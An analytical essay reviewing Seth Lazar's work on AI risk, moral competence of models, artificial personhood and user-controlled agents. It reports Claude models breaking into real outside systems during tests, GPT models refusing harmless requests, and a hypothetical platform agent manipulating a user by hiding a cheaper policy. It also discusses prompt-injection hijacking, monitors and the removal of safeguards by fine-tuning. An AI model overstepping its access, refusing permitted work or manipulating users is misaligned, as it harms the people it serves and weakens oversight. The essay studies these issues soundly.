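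The gap between discovery and use is more contentious. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that new technologies usually take a long time to become useful products. Lazar accepts this for some of the economy, but notes that the companies financing AI research also run software that billions of people use, and can put a new model into it with an update. By 2010, a research result on predicting which advertisements people would click could reach 700 million Facebook users within months.

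Lazar points out that AI's designers can build ethicists' advice into the system itself, whereas an ethicist cannot adjust a drug's side effects. He also thinks anticipatory ethics has already worked. Researchers warned early that machine learning would discriminate against minorities, companies corrected some of the worst systems, and the harm so far has been smaller than the research might have suggested. It is plausible that the warnings reduced harm from particular products, such as facial recognition software that worked badly on some groups, but this is hard to establish in general because the harm would also have been small if the warnings had been exaggerated.

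Lazar responds to the epistemic objections by asking which hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's AI entered a world with roughly today's institutions, instead of predicting how everything will turn out. These two restrictions define what he calls the technological horizon, the range of futures we can understand reasonably well from what we know now. For instance, language model agents would enter an economy that a few large platforms dominate, so they could easily concentrate power further. Lazar can treat this as a hazard to design against without predicting that it will happen.

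He adds that such conditional claims "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype". That is too strong, since a reader who constantly hears what powerful AI would do may well conclude that it is coming. He is harsher about the complaint that attention to future risks must come at the expense of present harms, calling it "wrong on every level". He says that attracting attention depends partly on political skill, and that future risks might be morally more serious than present ones. He also says that whether one cause helps or hinders another is an empirical matter, but he offers no data. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support him on public opinion, though not on how ministers spend their time. His verdict is also hard to reconcile with his own 2023 warning, which he does not mention, that concentrating on rogue AI might make other risks worse.

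### Is transformative AI over the horizon?

Lazar defines transformative AI as AI that rapidly changes almost every sector of society and has unprecedented capabilities that are hard to foresee in detail. He suspects that it can still be studied, though he compares forecasting the results of unlimited scientific progress to predicting what would follow from asking a genie for infinite wishes. He sees a non-trivial chance that someone will build transformative AI within a decade. If so, it will probably resemble current systems in its architecture, come from the companies that now lead the field, and enter a world whose large-scale institutions we would recognise.

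This brings AGI under the 2024 lecture's rule, because we can start to understand a technology now if it grows out of existing systems. The argument about architecture is shaky, though. Lazar compares AGI's likely resemblance to existing systems with the resemblance between GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. But hardly anyone who understood GPT-2 in 2019 could have predicted what R1 would be able to do. The point about companies is stronger, because if we know who will probably build transformative AI, we can try to influence them even if we can't foresee what they will build.

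Lazar suggests three ways to proceed. Philosophers can criticise a company's vision of the future, for example by asking a laboratory that promises safe superintelligence how the public would control it. They can identify assumptions in existing political theories that transformative AI would make false, such as that all persons have roughly similar abilities and need one another. More ambitiously, they can construct new theories, provided they explain how society would get from its present state to the one they describe.

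He soon applied a similar method to catastrophe. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Dubber and Lazar argued that states could lose control of autonomous cyber-weapons and suffer a catastrophe even without superintelligence. They complained that safety researchers had mostly described loss of control in vague terms, so Lazar was asking for more work on the subject.

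### "AGI might kill us all"

In the 2026 talk *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar said that AGI might kill us all, and added, "Do not downplay that possibility because it seems sci-fi." He thought that by the end of the 2030s people might no longer be able to use networked computers, or AI-enabled authoritarianism might dominate the world. He also said AI might be the best hope of escaping the crises that liberal democracies already face.

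But he did not make extinction the main subject of his research. The question he chose for his lab was "What if AGI doesn't kill us all?" He said that preventing extinction through governance is mostly a matter of implementation and political will, and called it "totally feasible; likely to be stuffed up." He found that less interesting for a philosopher than technical alignment, which he now works on through his research on moral competence.

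I think this understates how much philosophy is involved in preventing extinction. Someone has to decide who may order a laboratory to stop, and how much power people should give a government or an international body to enforce the order. These are questions about legitimacy, on which Lazar is an expert. He warned that reducing AI's risks encourages people to centralise authority, which could avert the worst outcomes but badly damage liberal democracy. If that is right, choosing the means of prevention is a hard problem in political philosophy, even if the technical measures are well known.

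### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply, has changed his view less than Lazar has. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Kapoor argued that AI, like electricity or the internet, could transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it. They also argued that it should remain a tool under human control. Lazar said it was "not remotely plausible" to describe AI itself as normal, because nothing else has come close to it, but he readily agreed that social and human factors will help determine its effects.

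The disagreement is therefore narrower than the slogans suggest, and has narrowed further. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Lazar thinks this is an open question, because he sees massive progress in areas where answers are hard to check, such as moral and legal reasoning. He also suspects that few obstacles may remain between AI that does science and autonomous superintelligence.

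Slow adoption protects people against some dangers. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt an AI system has ten years to find its faults. But slow adoption doesn't protect people against a system that causes harm from inside the laboratory testing it.

Something like this happened on a small scale in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

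The models were working on the task their testers had set, so this was not an AI takeover. But it shows that a machine can do unintended damage without a malicious person directing it, which weakens the contrast between "rogue humans" and rogue machines that Lazar and his co-authors drew in 2023. It also supports his sociotechnical approach, because the harm depended on both a human mistake in setting up the test and the models' reckless behavior.

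### What changed his mind?

The two parts of the 2023 premise have held up differently. The claim that dangerous systems were distant now looks wrong, or at least much too confident. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and has reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

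The claim that runaway AI would need an unforeseeable advance is harder to judge. Reasoning models were a major advance, but they came from applying known training methods to existing language models. In his talk, Lazar said superintelligence was plausibly beyond current architectures, "but don't bet against it", and named weak creativity as a main defect of current systems. That defect already looks less serious. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

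Lazar has explained why he expects more of AI, mainly through his account of reasoning models. It is a natural inference that this also made him more worried about extinction. It is also an inference that he gave up his 2023 ranking of risks. He wrote the 2023 reply with two co-authors and may never have held every part of it with equal conviction. He has not put a number on the chance of extinction, so nobody can say how far his estimate has moved.

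Nothing in the record shows that funding changed Lazar's views, and he was already bringing safety researchers and their critics together in 2023. His curriculum vitae lists several grants from 2024, including $480,000 in unrestricted support for work on sociotechnical AI safety from the Survival and Flourishing donor-advised fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival. He also received $500,000 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology for a project on the same subject, almost $1 million from the Templeton World Charity Foundation to study language model agents, and $50,000 from OpenAI for research on giving agents a "moral conscience".

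A third-party site's copy of his profile also lists a post at Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 to work on aligning superintelligence, which its founders think may arrive within a few years. Neither his curriculum vitae nor the founding team listed in Resolution's launch announcement confirms the post. Resolution has far more money than an academic lab, and its sole initial funder is the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

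### Persons without feelings

Lazar has openly changed his mind about whether an AI system could be a person. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) take up the task he set in 2025 of finding where existing political theory would fail in a world with very capable AI. Most philosophers who ask whether AI systems matter morally focus on whether they are sentient, meaning that they have experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start instead from Rawls, who held that a person, for political purposes, is anyone with two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life.

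They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle have both. They do not think current systems have these powers, or that the powers will emerge by accident. Developers would probably have to design for them. The system would not have to be superintelligent, but it would have to persist over time, since a person exercises the moral powers over a whole life.

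Defenders of Rawls could add sentience to his definition, or abandon the definition because it leads to such a strange result. Lazar briefly defended abandoning it in 2023, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar now argue against doing so. They also reject giving artificial persons exactly the same rights as humans. For example, a software agent might copy itself a million times overnight, and a democracy could hardly give every copy a vote. They tentatively prefer to accept that such systems would be persons and to rethink what different kinds of persons would owe one another.

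The main objection is that they have missed what matters most, which is whether a system can suffer. They answer that we owe people much more than the reduction of their suffering, and that human dignity rests on our ability to reason and choose how to live, not on the capacity to suffer, which we share with shrimp. This shows that sentience is not enough to make something a person, but not that it is unnecessary, because being a person might require both feelings and reason.

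To close that gap, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar rely on Rawls's principle that a state should not base its citizens' standing on claims that reasonable people can reject. Theories of consciousness contain many such claims. But leaving sentience out also takes a side, because citizens who believe that nobody can wrong an unfeeling machine would have to share political power with one because of a philosophical view they reject. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar want researchers to start measuring how close AI systems are to having the two powers, so that governments and laboratories can decide whether to create artificial persons before anyone creates them.

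## How does he think AI agents should behave, and whom should they serve?

In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), Lazar complained that researchers had split into two camps over generative AI, and that both were missing how language model agents would affect society over the next five to ten years, a period well within what he later called the technological horizon. One camp saw nothing new in generative AI, only companies profiting from other people's creative work and using a great deal of energy. The other looked past existing systems to an intelligence explosion that might wipe out humanity. Lazar thought the first camp had a strong empirical case and the second a more speculative one, though he allowed that agents might soon enable autonomous cyberattacks that would be "pretty catastrophic".

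He began with how developers had taught these models to behave. Usually, a model writes two answers, a person picks the better one, and the developers use many such choices to train the model towards answers people prefer. Lazar credited this method with making chatbots fit for public use. He also found GPT-4 surprisingly perceptive. He asked it to imagine being a robot that sees a woman leaving a supermarket with several bags and reaching for a small child's hand. Its answer favoured carrying the bags over holding the child's hand, which might make the woman and child uneasy.

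He doubted that this training would work as well for agents. People who rate a chatbot's answers are judging the behaviour that the developer wants to improve. An agent also acts, for instance by sending money or deleting files, and training it to write well does not guarantee that it will act well. Still, a model that grasps moral concepts can follow an instruction to pursue its goal without unreasonable harm to other things that matter, and to ask when unsure. This would partly answer the old worry that a machine will sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out. But it helps only if the agent obeys the instruction, and the Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 pursued their tasks recklessly.

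### Three forecasts

Lazar expected AI companions to spread first. He compared a companion that someone has talked to since their teens to a pet "held hostage by a private company", because whoever bought the company could make every companion nudge its user towards the new owner's politics.

The next step would be "attention guardians", agents that choose what their users see online. Social media feeds infer what people want from their clicks, which requires constant surveillance. A guardian could instead ask people what they want, and so help them follow the preferences they wish they had. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) add that language models can sort posts by quite subtle criteria and explain their choices, which older recommendation systems struggle to do. Their paper, *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, was first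 called *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*.

He foresaw "universal intermediaries", single agents through which people would use all their software. A company that controlled these agents would hold intermediary power in its most extreme form, but agents controlled by their users could free people from that power. The main obstacle was prompt injection, because an agent that can do more for its user can also do more damage if someone hijacks it.

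The forecast about capable agents has held up best. In 2024 Lazar thought models planned too badly to work unsupervised when the stakes were high, and they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Companions were easy to forecast because Replika and Character.AI already offered them. Attention guardians remain mostly a proposal, because the big platforms still choose what most people see. In 2026 Lazar still described agents as becoming universal intermediaries, not as having become them.

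### Why should an agent understand morality?

Lazar deliberately defines an aligned agent broadly, as one that responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it. He thinks people with rival definitions mostly disagree about which reasons apply and what counts as an appropriate response. In his 2026 essay for the Cosmos Institute, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he argues that such an agent needs moral competence, the ability to recognise, weigh and act on moral reasons. Agents will have to make moral judgements themselves, because they will meet far more kinds of situation than anyone can write rules for, and people cannot check every decision without losing the benefit of automation.

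He says this is also true of safety measures outside the model, such as a second system that watches an agent and blocks bad actions, because that system has to recognise which actions are bad. His argument is convincing for a monitor that looks for harm in general. But a monitor that only stops an agent from opening certain files needs hardly any moral judgement, and such narrow barriers might prevent some of the worst disasters.

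Lazar argues that moral subtlety matters even for avoiding extinction. People who worry mainly about extinction may disagree, since any machine can learn that killing everyone is wrong, but he answers that a very powerful system may never face so simple a choice. Every option might carry some risk of extinction, or the system might have to weigh a tiny chance of an astronomical loss against a likely but ordinary one. It would also have to judge when doing people's work for them would leave them unable to do it themselves, a danger close to the one he and Pascal described in 2024.

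A system could understand moral reasons and still do harm, so Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is knowing what the reasons support, from practical competence, which is acting on them. His lab has mostly studied analytical competence. He calls this a bet that may fail, because people who want to behave better don't usually start by getting a doctorate in moral philosophy. Moral understanding could also help a badly motivated system pass its tests.

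### How well do models reason about morality?

The lab's first proper test, a small one, was Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*. They thought earlier tests were too easy because the stories mentioned only what mattered morally, so the writer had already done much of the work. They assessed five abilities:

- spotting the morally relevant features of a situation;
- judging how important each one is;
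- explaining why it matters;
- reaching an overall conclusion;
- noticing what further information would help.

In the first experiment, six models and a group of lay people responded to 12 published stories, and 590 online assessors compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five abilities, and GPT-4o did better on four. The second experiment used 12 new stories that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and added answers from professional philosophers. Three of the six models were significantly worse than lay people at spotting the relevant facts.

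The gap was modest, although Kilov and colleagues call the result a "striking reversal". Their estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest model on this measure, implies that an assessor would still prefer its answer to the lay one about 41% of the time. The researchers had also picked the best lay answer to each story instead of a typical one. The philosophers did no better than the lay people, but that may reflect the assessors' tastes as much as the quality of the philosophers' answers.

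The result is now out of date. Lazar reports that in a later test with 1,000 cases, models picked out much the same features whether or not the researchers added distractions. He now thinks the best models probably reason about morality better than the median person, and that they match or beat experts at some analytical tasks.

His evidence about experts comes from *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar 2026). In an earlier benchmark, philosophers had written marking schemes for moral dilemmas, and models' essays had earned only about 60–75% of the marks. Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write marking schemes themselves for 100 dilemmas, and the models included 84–89% of what the philosophers had included. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' schemes broke the benchmark's rules, and that correcting those schemes raised the models' original essay scores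 by 18 points on average.

But four small models, which had scored only 54–58% on their essays, included 81–86% of the philosophers' points when they wrote marking schemes. Since a tiny model can nearly match the best ones at this task, it probably measures how many considerations a model can list much more than how well it weighs them. Zhu and Lazar accept that organising considerations into a sound answer is a different ability. "Expert level" is therefore a fair description of the best models' knowledge of what matters in a written dilemma, but it is less certain that they are as good at deciding what to do.

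### Do their values fit together?

Lazar now thinks coherence is the harder problem. If a model's judgements in different cases do not fit together, nobody can predict what it will do in a new case. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested coherence with "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a slightly better version of the same outcome. For example, a model that would rather save ten lives than protect a forest should not choose the forest when it could save twenty.

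They compared each step of 100 ladders with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and counted how often a model chose the step. If a model's values are coherent, that number should never fall as the outcome improves. On average, across 16 versions of various models, it never fell in 59.5% of the comparisons. The best result was 80.1%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, and the worst was 10.1%, from a model not yet trained in how to behave. The models could tell which steps were better, since they ordered them correctly about 97% of the time when comparing them directly.

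Earlier researchers had claimed that coherence grows with a model's size, but Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning mattered more. Reasoning raised the score of the smallest version of GPT-5.4 from 25.3% to 58.2%, about level with the largest version's 58.6%, while the middle-sized one reached 74.3%. But with reasoning, one version of the Chinese model GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. The test is very strict, since one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. Most of the models' choices still followed a rising trend quite closely, so the models have rough preferences that are unreliable in detail.

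The models were least coherent about religion and personal freedom. Lazar suspects that training gives a model a stable character only on subjects close to those it was trained on, and that on other subjects it reverts to the mix of characters it learned from the internet. He has not yet tested this. In replies to readers on the Cosmos Institute's site, he says a coherent character is more likely to come from a model together with the software around it than from the model alone.

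There is less evidence on whether models act on what they understand. In *Blind Refusal*, Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali asked models to help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules when doing so would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused these requests almost as often as requests that deserved refusal, whereas Grok rarely refused either kind. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two apart. Lazar blames the models' failures on their training, not a lack of ability. Blanket refusal matters politically because an agent that defends every rule gives more power to whoever writes the rules.

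### Whose morality?

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) argue in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that models shouldn't be measured against people, because no group of humans can supply the standard in a society with many moral outlooks. They instead tested whether nine models decided consistently in three invented jobs. In one, the agent monitors a factory where a chemical leak has begun, but it has orders to wait for a legal review. Rewording a scenario without changing any relevant fact changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points.

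The objection applies to Kilov and colleagues, who relied on the preferences of online assessors, but not to the ladders, which compare a model only with itself. Lazar also says he is not looking for a single right answer, and accepts any that is well argued and within a range that a liberal society can tolerate. Some such range is necessary because a perfectly consistent agent could still be cruel. Libert and colleagues call their conditions a "floor" for this reason. Their results are more troubling for his optimism about models' judgement, since a model that disregards distractions when it analyses a story may still be swayed by the wording when it has to act.

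*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Lazar co-wrote, proposes that when people disagree, an AI agent should do what those affected would agree to in a fair negotiation. Working this out every time would take too many resources, so the agent should follow ordinary rules in ordinary cases and simulate the negotiation when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. It picks the method with the highest expected mutual benefit, after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses. Mutual benefit is the product of everyone's gains, so it is zero if anyone gains nothing. For example, a town may ban noise after 10 pm, but if every neighbour has agreed to a New Year's Eve party, the agent should see that the reason for the rule no longer applies. In an experiment, simulated negotiation gave nearly perfect answers but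 used the most computation, and a mixed approach did almost as well with less. The researchers had written the correct answers themselves on contractualist principles, so the experiment shows that models can follow the method but doesn't test whether the method is right.

Lazar thinks a superintelligence may need a stricter standard than an ordinary agent. A selfish but reasonable libertarian is a tolerable neighbour, but would be alarming as the most powerful being on Earth. He prefers a "liberal superintelligence" to a "loving machine god" with the true morality built in, which ought to terrify anyone who disagreed with its idea of the good. Like a liberal state, a liberal superintelligence would act only on grounds that the people under its power could not reasonably reject. He adds in his replies that a model would need this restraint only to the extent that it exercised significant power.

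### Platform agents and agent advocates

An agent can reason well about morality and still work for the wrong person. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Lazar and the legal scholar Noam Kolt distinguish platform agents, which are controlled by a dominant technology company and tend to serve its interests, from agent advocates, which are controlled by their users and serve them. They expect platform agents to prevail by default, because the big platforms already have the customers and the data, and have billions of dollars of investment to recover. Newer companies such as OpenAI want to become platforms too.

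They fear three results. An agent that knew its user as well as a close friend does could manipulate that person far more effectively than today's advertising systems, which make statistical guesses about millions of people and have little effect on any one of them. Years of accumulated knowledge would also make the agent hard to leave. And its owner would gain power over more people, in more parts of their lives and in more important decisions.

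Suppose Ana asks her agent to find home insurance. A platform agent may have learned from her messages that a neighbour's flood frightened her and that she never reads contracts. The platform earns a commission from one insurer, so the agent talks about flooding, recommends that insurer's $900 policy and leaves out a rival's $750 policy with the same cover. Everything it tells her may be true. She could do her own research, but she got an agent to avoid having to do it.

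An agent advocate would run on her own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. It would ask the insurers' agents for quotes, tell them only what they needed to know, read the exclusions and recommend the $750 policy. She might still get a poor deal if an insurer's agent negotiated better than hers. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of similar ability, but an insurer has little reason to use a weaker agent.

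Suppose Ana's own house flooded two years ago and admitting it would double the price. Kapoor and colleagues say an advocate should act "exclusively" in its user's interests, which might mean hiding the flood if nobody was likely to find out. By Lazar's definition of alignment, the agent should also respond to the reasons against fraud. Levine and colleagues have a better phrase, "reasonably steerable", for an agent that follows its user's wishes within limits that other people could accept, as a good lawyer is loyal to a client but does not lie to the court.

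To make agent advocates possible, Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund capable open models, which anyone can download, and affordable computing power to run them. They want competition authorities to stop platforms from blocking other people's agents, and they want rules that let users take their data elsewhere. They also say a decentralised economy of agents needs shared systems to keep it safe and fair, an idea they draw from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which Lazar wrote with Alan Chan and others. Ana's agent would carry credentials that linked it to someone accountable. It would use an open protocol to talk to the insurers' agents, and a clearinghouse would check the transaction for fraud and give her a way to complain.

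Kapoor and colleagues admit that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed, and that a company selling advocates might later betray its users. They are too confident that clearinghouses would not become the new platforms. They argue that a clearinghouse performs only one function, but card networks do little except process payments and still have a lot of power over shops.

Loyal agents would not remove every political danger either. Lazar has warned that agents may replace many office workers, and that people with little to gain from the status quo are more willing to support leaders who attack democratic freedoms. A loyal agent could save a call-centre worker $150 on insurance, but that would not restore her job. Lazar also values taking part in politics for its own sake, so a citizen whose agent made all her political choices would lose that participation, even if the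 agent chose well.

### Can a decentralised agent economy be safe?

Lazar warned in 2026 that efforts to reduce AI's risks encourage people to centralise authority, and his plan for agents would instead spread control among millions of users. Central control has advantages for safety. A company that runs every copy of its agent can watch for attacks, correct a fault overnight and cut off a customer who is planning a crime. It can't do any of this with an open model on someone's own computer, and Lazar, Narayanan and Kapoor have pointed out that anyone with a small budget can remove such a model's safeguards through further training.

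Kapoor and colleagues accept that a decentralised agent economy would be riskier and that advocates might embolden criminals. They answer that credentials and clearinghouses would keep most agents honest, and that defensive agents could find and stop malicious ones. They say that advocates with suitable safeguards would be a "pareto improvement" on the default, making some people better off and nobody worse off. That cannot be quite right, because some people would fall victim to frauds that a platform would have blocked.

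The safeguards are also better suited to preventing fraud than catastrophe. A fraudster has to deal with other people's agents, which can refuse an agent that has no credentials, but someone who uses an agent to design a pathogen doesn't need to deal with anyone else. Defensive agents might catch an attack on a power grid, but they would probably not detect work on a biological weapon until after the weapon was released.

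Decentralisation is safer in one respect, because a single company's agent could fail or fall into the wrong hands for a billion people at once. This advantage shrinks if most advocates run on the same open model and share its faults. A morally competent agent would refuse to help with a massacre no matter who owned it, but the owner of an open model could train that refusal out as well.

A more promising compromise would be to put only the most dangerous abilities under central control and let users control their everyday agents. An agent doesn't need the ability to make a virus more contagious in order to compare insurance policies. Hacking is harder to separate, because the software skills that make an agent a good assistant also make it good at breaking into computer systems. Someone would have to decide which abilities to restrict, and that choice would also need to pass Lazar's "who"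 test.
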